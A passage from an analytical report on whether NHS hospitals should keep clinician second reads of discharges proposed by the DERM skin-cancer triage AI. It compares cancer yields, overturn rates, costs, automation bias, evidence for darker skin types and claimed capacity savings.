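A rough correction starts from the 1,022 lesions (the 711 and the 311) for which DERM gave a diagnosis. About 874 of these were not known to be cancer, and DERM proposed to discharge about 307 of those, or 35%. This figure still counts every precancer and atypical mole as a false alarm, although DERM is supposed to keep those patients on the pathway.

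Salford's 21% is close to the 23.7% that McLauchlan and colleagues reported for harmless lesions that dermatologists had biopsied. That figure shows that DERM would prevent few unnecessary biopsies, but it doesn't measure how many patients DERM could safely send home.

The sensitivity comparison has the same problem as the one in DERM-003. Dermatologists scored 88.5% because the researchers counted only the first diagnosis on the biopsy request, although the dermatologists had sent all of those cancers for biopsy.

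### Why the yields differ

The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain part of the gap between one in 300 and one in 78. But if the true rate were the same in both places, Salford would have four or more of the 11 cancers only about 4% of the time.

Most of the gap comes from differences in the mix of lesions. The next table puts both evaluations on the same scale, assuming that 8.2% of cases at the four sites were cancers, which is the rate among GP referrals there.

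| Per 1,000 assessed by DERM | Four sites | Salford |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 82 | 145 |
| Proposed discharges, all reviewed | 455 | 304 |
| Cancers found by the second read | 1.5 | 3.9 |

Salford had more cancers for DERM to miss, and DERM cleared fewer lesions there, so the missed cancers were spread among fewer reviews. These two differences would make Salford's yield about 2.7 times that of the four sites even if DERM and the readers performed equally well in both settings, but the actual yield was 3.9 times as high. The units also differ slightly, because Salford counted lesions and the four sites counted cases, which can include up to three lesions.

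Salford's inexperience may have contributed. The study covers the department's first three months with DERM, when 208 of 1,230 images (17%) were unsuitable for analysis. The company reported a rate of about 2% for failures of all kinds in 2025, though it may define failure differently from the study. Staff who are still learning to take the pictures may also let through lesions they should have excluded.

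Other data help show which yield is more typical. Thomas and colleagues reported second reads for two versions of the software in Birmingham and West Suffolk, and NICE's committee papers include Skin Analytics' own totals up to November 2023. The last column is the number of reviews multiplied by the £17 the company charges for each.

| Source | Reviews | Cancers found | Reviews per cancer (95% interval) | Fees per cancer |
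|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-site evaluation | About 2,110 | 7 | 300 (150–750) | £5,100 |
| Salford | 311 | 4 | 78 (31–285) | £1,300 |
| Thomas and colleagues, older version | 1,561 | 12 | 130 (75–250) | £2,200 |
| Thomas and colleagues, newer version | 1,783 | 0 | At least 480 | None found |
| Company data, 2020–23 | 11,372 | 101 | 113 (93–138) | £1,900 |

The zero is hard to trust because Anderson and colleagues suspected that many biopsy results had not yet arrived. The company's yield is probably too high because it excludes cases without a final diagnosis, including patients whom a dermatologist saw but did not biopsy, and few of those cases would have been cancer. Some of the 101 cancers may also have been found only when a patient returned. In the company's more recent data, McLauchlan and colleagues report a negative predictive value of 99.5%, or one known cancer per 200 benign labels.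 Together, these findings fit a yield of between one in 100 and one in 300.

### How much the second read adds to sensitivity

A low yield can make the second read look less useful than it is. If an updated version of DERM cleared twice as many harmless moles and missed the same cancers, readers would review twice as many cases for each cancer they found, but the second read would protect just as many people. A better measure of protection is the share of all known cancers that only the second read caught.

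If the 8.2% rate applies, the four sites had about 380 cancers, and the seven make up 1.8% of them. At Salford, the share was four of 148, or 2.7%, and in the company's data it was at most 101 of 3,600, or 2.8%. These figures are close to the estimate NICE gave that a review would raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. Walton and colleagues based that estimate on a DERM service in Leicester. Outsiders can't check it because their published report omits the Leicester counts as confidential, so the agreement with three other datasets is useful.

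So a second read seems to catch two or three of every 100 known cancers. The true share is a little lower, because the total leaves out cancers nobody has found.

### Which cancers the readers find

Most of the seven cancers at the four sites were low-risk basal cell carcinomas, for which a delay might mean a bigger operation but would very rarely be fatal.

The squamous cell carcinoma at Salford was more serious. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a long delay can mean diagnosis at a more advanced stage, which significantly worsens the outcome for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

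Neither evaluation was large enough to show how often the second read catches a melanoma. The company's data in NICE's papers give a better idea. The 101 patients with cancer whom DERM would have discharged had:

| Cancer | Patients | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 47 | 242 |
| Melanoma | 33 | 345 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 16 | 711 |
| Other skin cancers | 5 | 2,274 |

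More than half of these patients had something other than a basal cell carcinoma, and a third had melanoma, so the four-site evaluation does not show that second readers find only trivial cancers.

### What an overturn measures

Second readers overturn far more discharges than the number of cancers justifies. NICE's committee quoted overturn rates of 40% to 50%, which come from the newer software in Thomas and colleagues' study. Rates elsewhere were lower.

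| Service | Overturn rate | Overturned cases that the hospital then discharged |
|---|---|---|
| West Suffolk, newer version | 49% | 26% |
| Birmingham, newer version | 40% | 39% |
| Four-site evaluation | 36% | 41% |
| Leicester | 29% | 76% (confirmed benign) |
| Salford | 26% | Not reported |

Few overturns correct a missed cancer. One in 108 overturns did at the four sites, and one in 20 at Salford. Others correct a smaller error. Among the 11,372 proposed discharges in the company's data, dermatologists or pathologists diagnosed 441 actinic keratoses, 83 cases of Bowen's disease, 637 atypical moles and 21 other conditions that needed a referral. DERM is supposed to flag all of these. These cases and the cancers together make up 11% of the proposed discharges.

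An overturn rate of 36% is about three times that. If the four sites had a similar mix, about two-thirds of the overturns would have been on harmless lesions, even if the readers had caught every one of these errors.

Caution probably explains many of those. NIHR ARC KSS describes the second read as "risk averse". A reader may share the blame for a missed cancer after wrongly agreeing with DERM, but loses nothing by referring a harmless mole. The reader also can't touch the lesion, question the patient or look again in three months, and a referral sends the patient to someone who can.

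Sometimes the second reader has different information from the AI. Thomas and colleagues gave second readers the patient's clinical information, which DERM does not use. A reader might reasonably overturn DERM's decision on a mole that looks harmless but has doubled in size. The hospital dermatologists who took over these cases sometimes also had better photographs, taken with a separate camera. When they discharged a patient whom the reader had sent on, the extra photographs may have settled the doubt.

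Hospitals also handle overturned cases differently. Leicester's dermatologists confirmed 76% of the overturned lesions as benign, while West Suffolk's discharged only 26% of overturned cases, although nobody there had found a cancer among them. The second readers in both services worked for Skin Analytics, so the difference may reflect local habits more than the readers. An overturn rate is therefore a poor measure of DERM's accuracy, though it is a good measure of how much work the second read sends back to the hospital.

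The second read lowers specificity, as NICE notes. In the example of 1,000 lesions, DERM alone clears 658 of the 940 cancer-free lesions (70%). If a second reader overturns 36% of the proposed discharges, only about 421 (45%) leave the pathway at this stage. Hospital dermatologists then discharge many of the others, but those patients have waited longer and spent more time worrying about cancer.

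### What each cancer costs to find

At £17 a review, the four sites' rate implies about £5,100 in fees per cancer found, with a plausible range of £2,500 to £12,800. A dermatologist reading ordinary referrals at those sites would see a cancer in about one case in 12. The second read costs much more per cancer because DERM has already picked out nearly all the cancers.

The overturned cases also cost money, and there were 108 for each cancer found. NICE prices a virtual review by NHS staff at £8.20, which would bring the total to about £6,000. This excludes appointments and biopsies for the 64 patients per cancer who stayed on the pathway. At Salford, finding each cancer took 20 clinic assessments and about nine biopsies.

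Whether £6,000 is good value depends on the cancer. Health economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health, and NICE has traditionally been willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000 for one. At those prices, finding a cancer earlier is worth £6,000 if it gives the patient the equivalent of roughly two and a half to four months of healthy life. Catching an invasive melanoma before it spreads could easily do that, but finding a low-risk basal cell carcinoma a few months sooner probably would not.

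Three economic analyses have compared DERM with and without the check. The first two report the value returned for every £1 spent, and the third, the company's model, reports costs and QALYs per patient.

| Analysis | With second read | Without second read |
|---|---|---|
| Four-site evaluation, hospitals | £1.70 | £2.00 |
| Four-site evaluation, community hub | £1.10 | £1.00 |
| Leicester | £1.05 | £1.88 (removed or reduced) |
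| Company model, cost | £466 | £445 |
| Company model, QALYs | 11.1925 | 11.1917 |

In hospitals, removing the check makes the service modestly better value at the four sites and much better value in Leicester. The community hub showed the opposite, but this may mean little because it had only 537 patients. Even without the check, DERM was not the best option at the four sites. NIHR ARC KSS reports a return of £2.50 for teledermatology without AI, but warns that this is probably inflated because the comparison data came disproportionately from the best services.

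The analyses differ on whether the second read improves patients' overall health. The four-site evaluators also ran a cost-utility analysis, which compares costs with QALYs, and found that patients did slightly better at every site without the second read, whereas in the company's model they did slightly worse without it. A check that finds cancers can reduce overall health only if the extra biopsies, waiting and worry do more harm than the earlier diagnoses do good. That is possible, but the evaluators had little data on missed cancers or anxiety and called their results broadly inconclusive. In their model, using DERM led to higher costs and worse health than the comparison pathway at Bristol and at Chelsea and Westminster, but lower costs and better health at the other two sites.

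The company wants hospitals to drop the second read, but in its own model the check costs £24,655 per QALY, which is within NICE's traditional cost-effectiveness range. The modelled gain is 0.0008 QALYs per patient, or about seven hours of healthy life.

The model may overstate the cost. It assumes that DERM discharges 36.9% of patients on its own but only 15.7% with a second read, which implies that readers overturn 57% of its discharge decisions. No service in the table above had a rate that high. With fewer overturns, the check would cost less, although it might also find fewer cancers. NICE's academic assessors doubted that the accuracy data were good enough to support any model of this kind, so the £24,655 is best treated as a sign that the second read is neither clearly wasteful nor clearly good value.

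### Whether the reader stays independent

All these figures depend on readers judging each lesion independently, even though they know DERM has called it benign. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it properly.

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl and colleagues found that good AI advice made clinicians more accurate, but faulty advice misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. They tested clinicians on stored skin images, with no patients at stake.

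Second readers rejected a quarter to a half of DERM's decisions, which is evidence that they did not simply defer to it. At Salford, dermatologists who saw patients in person could also see DERM's diagnosis, but they often ignored it. They named the exact condition in 61.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, compared with 28.6% for DERM.

But a reader who is cautious about most lesions, and easily overturns the AI when a mole looks a little odd, can still defer to it on an early melanoma that looks ordinary. The benign label may remove any remaining doubt. At the four sites, a reader would see a detectable cancer about once in 300 cases. At ten minutes a case, that is about 50 hours of reading between cancers, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

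In Thomas and colleagues' study, overturn rates rose slightly after the 2022 upgrade, from 36.0% to 39.6% in Birmingham and from 48.2% to 49.2% in West Suffolk. Growing trust in the software might be expected to lower these rates, but the newer version cleared a larger share of cases, and probably more borderline ones, so readers had more to object to. Salford's rate two years later was lower, at 26%, but the rates alone can't show whether this reflects growing trust, better software or different readers.

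Earnshaw and colleagues worry about automation bias too, but the 2025 colonoscopy study they cite was about deskilling, a separate danger in which doctors who get used to AI may perform worse without it. Deskilling could matter after a hospital drops the second read. According to NICE's committee papers, Skin Analytics plans to consider bringing it back when investigating a missed cancer. By then, the hospital's dermatologists might have spent years looking only at lesions that DERM had flagged, and would be out of practice at spotting a cancer among lesions that look harmless.

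To reduce automation bias, the Salford researchers suggest that DERM should give dermatologists a broad category (malignant, premalignant or benign) instead of a specific diagnosis that is usually wrong. This could help in the clinic but not at the second read, where the reader already sees only the category "benign". Hiding the label would not help either, since every lesion in the queue has the same one. A service would have to mix in lesions that DERM had flagged, so that readers no longer knew the label in advance. They would then read some cases that a hospital dermatologist was going to assess anyway. At £17 per read, adding one flagged lesion for every four proposed discharges would raise the cost of the check by a quarter.

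## Whether review can be limited to some patients

A hospital can have clinicians review only the patients about whom there is little evidence, or for whom a missed cancer would do the most harm, and let the software discharge the rest. NICE takes this approach by requiring a clinician to review people with black or brown skin. In the comments that NICE published, the clinician at the long-running teledermatology trust also preferred selective review, and the University of Birmingham team suggested it for people with darker skin.

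The difficulty is that the hospital has to pick the cases in advance, without knowing which of them are cancers.

### Four ways to choose the cases

Suppose DERM proposes to discharge 1,000 lesions. About five would be cancers that a full second read would find, including one or two melanomas, based on the negative predictive value of 99.5% that McLauchlan and colleagues report. A good rule for choosing which lesions to review would select few of the 1,000 but include most of the five cancers.

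A hospital can select patients for review by group, as NICE does with skin types 5 and 6. This group warrants review because DERM's accuracy in it is uncertain. Skin Analytics reports on its equality of access page that staff record 6–8% of its NHS cases as one of these types, so a clinician would review about 70 of the 1,000. The company's lower figure of 2–4% is consistent with this if it is a share of all patients, because DERM proposes to discharge fewer than half of them. The 70 reviews would probably find none of the five cancers, because skin cancer is rare in people with dark skin.

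Review could also be limited to patients with risk factors. In *Outcomes of Urgent Suspected Cancer, Urgent, and Routine Skin Lesion Referrals* (Elaribi and Atwan, 2025), a consultant in South East Wales assessed 1,203 patients from images and referral letters. The consultant relied mainly on the images, but also considered age, previous skin cancer, a weakened immune system, sunbed use and whether the lesion had changed or bled. DERM uses none of this information. A hospital that already collects a medical history by questionnaire could use the answers to select some of DERM's proposed discharges for clinician review.

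The hospital could also select cases for review by body site or by the type of benign lesion that DERM named. It can't select by type of cancer, because DERM has called all of these lesions benign. NICE's committee papers, which include the review by Walton and colleagues, list six benign labels: ordinary mole, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless warty growth), solar lentigo (a sun spot), dermatofibroma (a firm, harmless nodule), benign vascular lesion and a generic benign label. A hospital worried mainly about melanoma might review only the lesions that DERM labelled as moles.

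In the Welsh data, the consultant diagnosed 78 moles, 140 seborrhoeic keratoses and 115 lesions outside the study's main categories among 540 urgent referrals. If DERM's discharges had a similar mix, roughly 230 to 360 of the 1,000 would be moles to review, depending on how many of the 115 other lesions it would also discharge. Reviewing them could catch a melanoma that DERM had mistaken for a mole, but not one it had called a seborrhoeic keratosis. It would also miss most of the squamous and basal cell carcinomas, which account for most of DERM's known errors.

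A hospital could also use body site to decide which discharges to review. A basal cell carcinoma beside the eye can do more damage than one on the back, so the hospital might review every discharge of a lesion near the eyes, nose or mouth. This would protect the patients whom delay could harm most, but there is no evidence that DERM makes more mistakes at these sites.

The hospital could instead review only the lesions that fell just below the threshold for suspicion. The Chelsea and Westminster trial ran DERM at two settings. At the less cautious setting, DERM would have cleared 607 lesions, including six cancers. The more cautious setting flagged 74 of these, including two of the cancers. A clinician who reviewed only those 74 would have read 12% of the discharges and had the chance to catch a third of the missed cancers. In the example, that is about 120 reviews covering one or two of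 the five cancers, though an estimate based on six cancers could easily be wrong.

The other four cancers in the trial scored too low to be borderline. This is the main weakness of selecting by score, which works only if the software gives doubtful cases borderline scores. If DERM tended to miss pink melanomas, it might score them as clearly harmless, and no clinician would see them.

Choosing patients for review by score also requires a score that the hospital can interpret. DERM gives hospitals a label, so Skin Analytics would have to supply the scores or do the sorting itself. Moleanalyzer pro, which NICE considered alongside DERM, shows a score and treats anything from 0 to 0.2 as inconspicuous. But the score measures how closely a lesion resembles images of cancers, so 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance of cancer. A hospital would need to know how many lesions at each score turn out to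 be cancer before deciding which scores require review.

Finally, a hospital can review a random sample of discharges. A clinician who reads one in ten would catch, on average, 0.5 of the five cancers in every 1,000 discharges, and there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them. The clinician would have to read about 370 of the 1,000 for a 90% chance of including at least one. A random sample therefore protects few patients directly, but it is useful for monitoring because it can reveal errors nobody thought to look for.

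| Discharges reviewed | Reviews per 1,000 | Cancers among them, out of five | What the review would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 5 | Cancers the reader also misses |
| Skin types 5 and 6 | About 70 | Close to 0 | Nearly all cancers in other patients |
| Lesions labelled as moles | 230–360 | 2 at most | Most carcinomas, and melanomas given another label |
| Borderline scores | About 120 | 1 or 2 | Cancers that scored as clearly harmless |
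| Random tenth | 100 | 0 or 1 | Nine out of ten missed cancers |

The methods can be combined. A hospital that reviewed skin types 5 and 6, borderline scores and a random tenth of the rest would read about 260 of the 1,000 discharges, or about a quarter, and might catch two of the five cancers. It would find one cancer per 130 reviews, compared with one per 200 if the clinician read everything. On these figures, selective review is only slightly more efficient than full review, and its main benefit is that it costs less. It would do better if researchers found a feature that most of DERM's missed cancers share.

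### The evidence on black and brown skin

The two main trials of DERM provide little evidence on darker skin. NICE notes that DERM-003 included nobody with black skin, and that the Chelsea and Westminster trial included about six people with black skin (1%). In DERM-003, Marsden and colleagues found that only 2.2% of participants had skin types 4 to 6 and that nobody with type 5 or 6 had skin cancer, so the trial can't show how well DERM detects cancer in people with type 5 or 6 skin.

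Data are scarce partly because skin cancer is much rarer in people with dark skin. Black and Asian patients account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. In figures that Skin Analytics gave NICE, 6.6% of urgent referrals of white patients led to a skin cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.4% for both black and Asian patients.

The best evidence comes from routine use. Skin Analytics told NICE in 2024 that DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions in patients with skin types 5 and 6 and identified all 27 cancers. NICE's committee said this suggested that DERM was as accurate in people with black or brown skin as in people with white skin, but stressed that there was little data.

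A perfect record on 27 cancers is weak evidence. Software that caught 90% of cancers would have about a 6% chance of catching all 27, and software that caught 95% would have a 25% chance. The 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity in this group runs from 87% to 100%. At 87%, DERM would miss 13 of every 100 cancers, compared with about two in patients overall. The result makes a disastrous failure unlikely, but it can't rule out a miss rate several times higher than in white patients.

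Some missed cancers may also remain undiscovered. Skin Analytics argued to NICE that healthcare professionals are less accurate when they assess lesions in black and Asian patients. If so, second readers are more likely to agree with DERM when it wrongly clears a cancer in one of these patients, and the lesion would be recorded as benign. That would weaken the company's own evidence. It would also weaken the case for the review, because clinicians would correct fewer of DERM's mistakes in these patients.

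Skin Analytics now says that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in these patients since 2020. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of cancers, which the company's equality page does not give. If between 3.5% and 8% of the 116,419 lesions in the data from McLauchlan and colleagues came from patients with skin types 5 and 6, and cancer was as common among them as in the 2024 figures, DERM would have assessed roughly 55 to 125 cancers in this group in two years. A perfect record on 100 cancers would put its sensitivity at 96% or higher, but this would not account for any cancers that the readers also missed.

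This estimate also affects how long the review must last. The clinician at the long-running teledermatology trust thought it would take many years to gather enough cases, and Skin Analytics complained that NICE had not said how much data would be enough. With DERM in use at 25 trusts, cases may now be accumulating fast enough to narrow the uncertainty within NICE's three-year period. But NICE would still need to decide what sensitivity it wants and how certain it needs to be.

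In the meantime, the review is cheap, but clinicians will rarely find a cancer. If DERM discharges half of the lesions in this group and is as sensitive here as it is overall, a clinician would find about one cancer in 1,600 reviews. Even if its sensitivity were 87%, a clinician would find about one in 280, similar to the rate for all patients at the four NHS sites. A hospital that judged the review only by the number of cancers found would probably stop it.

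There are two better reasons to keep the review. First, a missed melanoma may do more harm in these patients, who already tend to be diagnosed later. According to the company's figures, doctors find 79% of melanomas in black patients and 86% in Asian patients at stage 1 or 2, compared with at least 94% in other groups. Second, the review produces data that the hospital would not get otherwise. Under what NHS England calls a "dual pathway", a dermatologist also reviews the images that DERM assesses, so each case adds to the evidence on DERM's accuracy.

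One commenter on NICE's draft proposed using AI only for skin types with good evidence already. That would avoid the risk, but would also stop the evidence on other skin types from growing. Skin Analytics objected that excluding people with black or brown skin could worsen existing inequalities. This objection has less force against having a clinician also review these patients' cases, because they would still get the photographs and the AI assessment.

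### Who counts as having black or brown skin

The rule also depends on staff recording skin type correctly. The Fitzpatrick scale groups people by how easily their skin burns or tans in the sun, which is related to skin colour but not the same. Two members of staff could put the same patient in different groups. If one records type 4 instead of type 5, the platform does not send the case to a clinician.

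The company's figures suggest that the recording of skin type varies. In 2024, it told NICE that 3.5% of its patients had skin types 5 or 6, and it now puts the figure at 6–8%. Nationally, only 4.5% of patients on the urgent pathway are from black, Asian or mixed ethnic groups, and many of them have skin lighter than type 5. Services in ethnically diverse cities could explain some of the difference, but staff may also be recording some patients' skin as darker than it is. If so, some of the cancers that DERM caught in patients recorded as type 5 or 6 were in people with lighter skin.

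NICE's clinical experts recommended spectrophotometry, in which a device measures the light that skin reflects. They said it measures melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, more accurately. In the 2025 version of its evidence plan, NICE therefore said researchers should "ideally" use it. In the current version, revised in March 2026, NICE asks for Fitzpatrick type "or other validated classification scale".

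The change makes data collection easier, because hospitals already record Fitzpatrick type and need no new device, but the results are harder to interpret. If most of the cancers are in patients with type 5, combining types 5 and 6, as NICE does, could hide a problem that affects only the darkest skin. With a continuous measurement, researchers could check whether DERM's accuracy falls gradually as skin gets darker, and a hospital could set the cut-off for review accordingly.

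### Lesions and conditions the software does not assess

Autonomous discharge is already selective, because the software does not assess every lesion. The academic group that assessed the evidence for NICE reported that studies excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of features such as hair or body site. At the four NHS sites, DERM assessed 5,878 of 7,447 lesions, leaving out 21%.

These exclusions work like a review rule based on body site, and they matter most for the patients on whom there is least evidence. NICE notes that people from black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, where the risk of cancer is higher. Those lesions go to a dermatologist whatever the hospital decides about second reads. DERM's record in skin types 5 and 6 therefore doesn't cover some of the most dangerous lesions in these patients, but as long as staff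 apply the exclusions, DERM won't rule out cancer in those lesions without a dermatologist seeing them.

The exclusions also limit how much work the software can save. Many of the lesions DERM can't assess are suitable for ordinary teledermatology. In Skin Analytics' economic model, 81% of people were assumed to be eligible for DERM and 90% for teledermatology. A hospital that adopts DERM must therefore keep a dermatologist-led service for the people who aren't eligible for it.

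DERM can rule out cancer without identifying the patient's condition, and it probably gives many of these cases its generic benign label. A hospital could have a clinician review only the discharges with that label. This would help patients who need a diagnosis and might catch an occasional rare cancer that resembles none of the conditions DERM can identify. It would help less with common cancers, because DERM can also misclassify these as a mole or a seborrhoeic keratosis, and the clinician would not review those discharges.

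### Cancers elsewhere on the body

No second read can find a cancer that nobody photographed. *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals* (Eid, Elaribi and colleagues, 2026) shows how common such cancers can be. The study compared two groups of patients at a Welsh dermatology service between July and December 2025. The same consultant saw 201 patients in person and assessed another 378 from images.

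In the face-to-face group, the consultant found 25 lesions that GPs had not referred, and 24 of them were skin cancers: 19 basal cell carcinomas, four squamous cell carcinomas and one very early melanoma. The referred lesions included 57 invasive cancers, so examining the rest of the skin raised the total to 81. A dermatologist or an AI assessing photographs of only the referred lesions would have missed all 24.

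These figures don't apply directly to the people DERM would discharge. Consultants had sent patients to the face-to-face clinic if they were frail, were at high risk or had worrying lesions. These patients had a median age of 77, compared with 63 in the image group, and their referred lesions were about twice as likely to be cancer. Younger patients with harmless-looking moles would have far fewer cancers elsewhere.

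Even so, unphotographed cancers could outnumber the cancers DERM misses. If they were a tenth as common among discharged patients as in the Welsh clinic, there would be about 12 per 1,000 patients, compared with the five that a second read would find. Most would be basal cell carcinomas, but so are most of the cancers DERM misses. A hospital might therefore find more cancers through full skin examinations than through second reads.

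The usual reply, which the clinical experts advising NICE accepted, is that hospitals lack the capacity for full examinations. A dermatologist reading photographs in place of DERM would not provide one either, and a face-to-face appointment helps only if the dermatologist has time to look beyond the referred lesion. The cancers that Eid and colleagues found are therefore an argument against relying on photographs, and they count against AI only where it replaces a full examination that the patient would otherwise have had.

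Eid and colleagues suggest reserving face-to-face assessment for patients at higher risk, even if the referred lesion looks harmless. These patients include people with a personal or family history of melanoma, several atypical moles, a previous non-melanoma skin cancer or a weakened immune system. In the Welsh service, a consultant had to read each referral to choose the patients, which used some of the time the image pathway saved. A questionnaire could identify many of them before DERM assessed their lesions. Seeing 100 of these patients for 20 minutes each would take as long as 200 ten-minute second reads.

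## Whether dropping the review frees capacity and shortens waits

Supporters of autonomous discharge often treat three claims as one: that hospitals will discharge more patients at triage, that dermatologists will spend fewer hours on urgent referrals, and that the remaining patients will be seen sooner. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. A discharge saves little time if a dermatologist would have needed only a few minutes to make the same decision, and freeing dermatologists' hours does not shorten a wait if the delay is in the pathology laboratory.

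### How many more patients leave at triage

Skin Analytics has published two sets of discharge rates for Chelsea and Westminster. Its commercial director, Rachael Dovey, gives one in *Evidence-Based Evolution*, a set of slides that also covers West Suffolk. The other is on the company's web page about Chelsea and Westminster's autonomous pathway. The Salford study provides an independent comparison.

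| Hospital and source | Teledermatology alone | DERM with second read | Autonomous DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea and Westminster, slides | 31% | 48% | 58% |
| Chelsea and Westminster, web page | 37% | 49% | 54% |
| West Suffolk, slides | Not given | 11% | 22% |
| Salford, Earnshaw and colleagues | Not given | 22% | 29% (calculated below) |

The web page labels its figures "Modelled on pilot numbers", so the 54% is a projection. The 54% is made up of 36% discharged by DERM and 18% discharged afterwards by the trust's dermatologists. Dovey gives the set of figures that includes the 58% under the heading "The ambition", without dates or patient numbers, which suggests that the 58% is a projection too.

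It is harder to tell whether West Suffolk's 22% was measured or calculated from older records. Dovey reports that the trust has moved to autonomous use, so the figure could be a measurement. It could equally be a calculation, because second readers there overturned 49% of DERM's proposed discharges in the study by Thomas and colleagues, and overturning about half of 22% leaves 11%.

Only the Salford figure with a second read is clearly an independent measurement. Earnshaw and colleagues found that 274 of 1,230 lesions (22.3%) were discharged before an in-person appointment, and they count all 274 as appointments saved by the AI. That is too generous, because DERM had proposed only 231 of those discharges. The other 43 were apparently lesions that DERM could not analyse from the images and that a dermatologist cleared without its help. If DERM had worked autonomously, the 80 lesions that reviewers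 sent on would also have been discharged, bringing the total to 354 (29%).

Dropping the review therefore adds about seven percentage points at Salford, 11 at West Suffolk, and five or ten at Chelsea and Westminster, depending on which company figures one uses. Similarly, in the four-site evaluation, 447 more of the 4,639 cases (about 10%) would have left the pathway without the review.

At Chelsea and Westminster, most of the increase in discharges over teledermatology comes from introducing DERM with the review still in place. This is odd, because a dermatologist still looks at every lesion. Some patients may be getting two chances of discharge, since a hospital dermatologist can still send home patients whom the second reader refers on. The company may also have compared different periods or different mixes of patients. In either case, a hospital could get much of the advertised increase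 without giving up the review.

### How many hours that saves

Discharge rates are a poor guide to workload. At West Suffolk, the discharge rate doubles without the clinician review, but the share of patients who avoid a face-to-face appointment rises only from 65% to 73%. Most of the patients whom the review kept on the pathway must already have been avoiding a clinic appointment, perhaps because dermatologists booked them directly for surgery. The trust had 3,720 urgent referrals in 2023/24. If the percentages apply to all of them, dropping the review saves about 300 appointments a year. At 20 minutes each, that is 100 hours, or one four-hour clinic every two weeks.

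The saving at Chelsea and Westminster can be estimated in the same way, using the web page's discharge rates, the company's ten minutes for reading a case and the 36% overturn rate from the four sites. For every 100 patients, dropping the review would save:

- 36 second reads, or six hours
- 13 further readings by hospital dermatologists of the cases that second readers overturn, or about two hours
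- up to five face-to-face appointments, or less than two hours

That is nearly ten hours of dermatologists' time per 100 patients, but six of those hours are the second readers' time. If the second readers work for Skin Analytics, the hospital's own dermatologists gain less than four hours.

The company's projection for the South East is much larger. According to Stanciuc, it estimates that DERM will free 13,500 consultant hours a year across the region, or about 27,000 appointments. Shared equally among 18 trusts, that would be 750 hours a year each, enough for three to four 4-hour clinics a week.

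Dividing the hours by the appointments gives 30 minutes per appointment, although the company elsewhere allows 20 minutes for a face-to-face appointment and ten for a teledermatology review. The projection may assume longer appointments, or it may assume that every discharged patient would otherwise have had both a review and an appointment. The total changes a great deal with this assumption:

| What each of the 27,000 patients would otherwise have had | Hours saved a year |
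|---|---|
| A 30-minute appointment, or a review and then an appointment | 13,500 |
| A 20-minute face-to-face appointment | 9,000 |
| A ten-minute teledermatology review ending in discharge | 4,500 |

All three totals compare DERM with a service that does not use it. A trust that already uses DERM with a second read would gain less from the rollout.

The projection also does not cover what happens to patients after they leave the urgent pathway. NICE's clinical experts doubted that DERM would increase capacity if many of them moved to the non-urgent list. If DERM discharges someone with an inflamed patch of skin that a dermatologist could have diagnosed from the photographs, and the GP then makes a routine referral, the hospital saves a 10-minute reading but adds a 20-minute appointment. The saving over teledermatology would disappear if half of the patients discharged by DERM later needed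 an appointment that a dermatologist's reading would have avoided.

Nobody has published that proportion. NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025) lists freed capacity among the benefits attributed to DERM, but says it is unclear whether the software could free up staff. NICE has since released a tool for estimating the effect on budgets and staffing. Skin Analytics' *NICE Resource Impact Tool* describes it as "new data" on savings that release capacity. A hospital can use such a tool to estimate what it would save if the assumed discharge rates and appointment times were right, but not to find out whether patients come back through the routine list.

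### Why good teledermatology shrinks the gain

A hospital that sees every urgent patient in person has the most to gain from DERM, because each discharge saves an appointment. Where dermatologists already read photographs, they discharge many of the same patients themselves. In the Chelsea and Westminster trial, DERM and the dermatologists cleared almost the same share of harmless lesions, and NICE concluded that the two might have similar discharge rates.

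Skin Analytics replied that DERM discharges patients before the hospital's dermatologists see them, so its discharges add to theirs. But DERM raises the total only when it discharges patients whom the dermatologists would have kept. For the other patients it discharges, it only saves the dermatologists from reading their cases.

How often it also saves an appointment depends on how cautious the dermatologists are. The company's economic model drew on estimates of teledermatology's specificity that ranged from 35%, in pilots of DERM, to 84.3%, in the research organisation Cochrane's review of published studies. Of the 940 cancer-free lesions in the earlier example, dermatologists would send on 611 at the lower figure and 148 at the higher one. DERM's specificity in the model is 42%, so it can prevent many appointments where dermatologists would send on 611 of these lesions, but few where they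 would send on 148.

This is why NICE accepted that DERM could be cost-effective compared with face-to-face assessment but was less certain about the comparison with well-established teledermatology. At the prices given earlier, assessing 100 patients with DERM costs £3,000. If it discharges 36 of them, the hospital saves about £300 on readings, which NICE prices at £8.20 each. Avoided appointments and biopsies would have to save the other £2,700. On the web page's figures, 17 more patients per 100 are discharged with DERM than with teledermatology alone, so each extra discharge would have to save the NHS about £160. If the dermatologists would have discharged the same patients anyway, DERM would save little beyond the £300 for readings. Consistent with this, the four-site evaluators estimated a higher return for teledermatology without AI, although they distrusted their comparison data.

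Staffing is also a constraint. A hospital that can't recruit a dermatologist might reasonably pay more than the normal cost for an hour of one's time. In NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, which collects the comments on its draft guidance, the clinician at the long-running teledermatology trust said staff had refined their service for seven years. It still could not keep up after urgent referrals rose by 175% in 2021, and more than 4,000 patients were on its routine list. Saving even ten minutes a patient is useful to a trust in that position.

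Many areas have no teledermatology service and still send every urgent patient to a clinic. DERM needs trained staff to take the photographs, so these areas would have to introduce teledermatology at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison would then include savings that the photographs alone might have produced. NHS England has asked trusts to record how much dermatology time they use before and after introducing DERM, but trusts in these areas would also need a period of teledermatology without DERM to isolate the AI's contribution.

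### What happened to waits at 24 trusts

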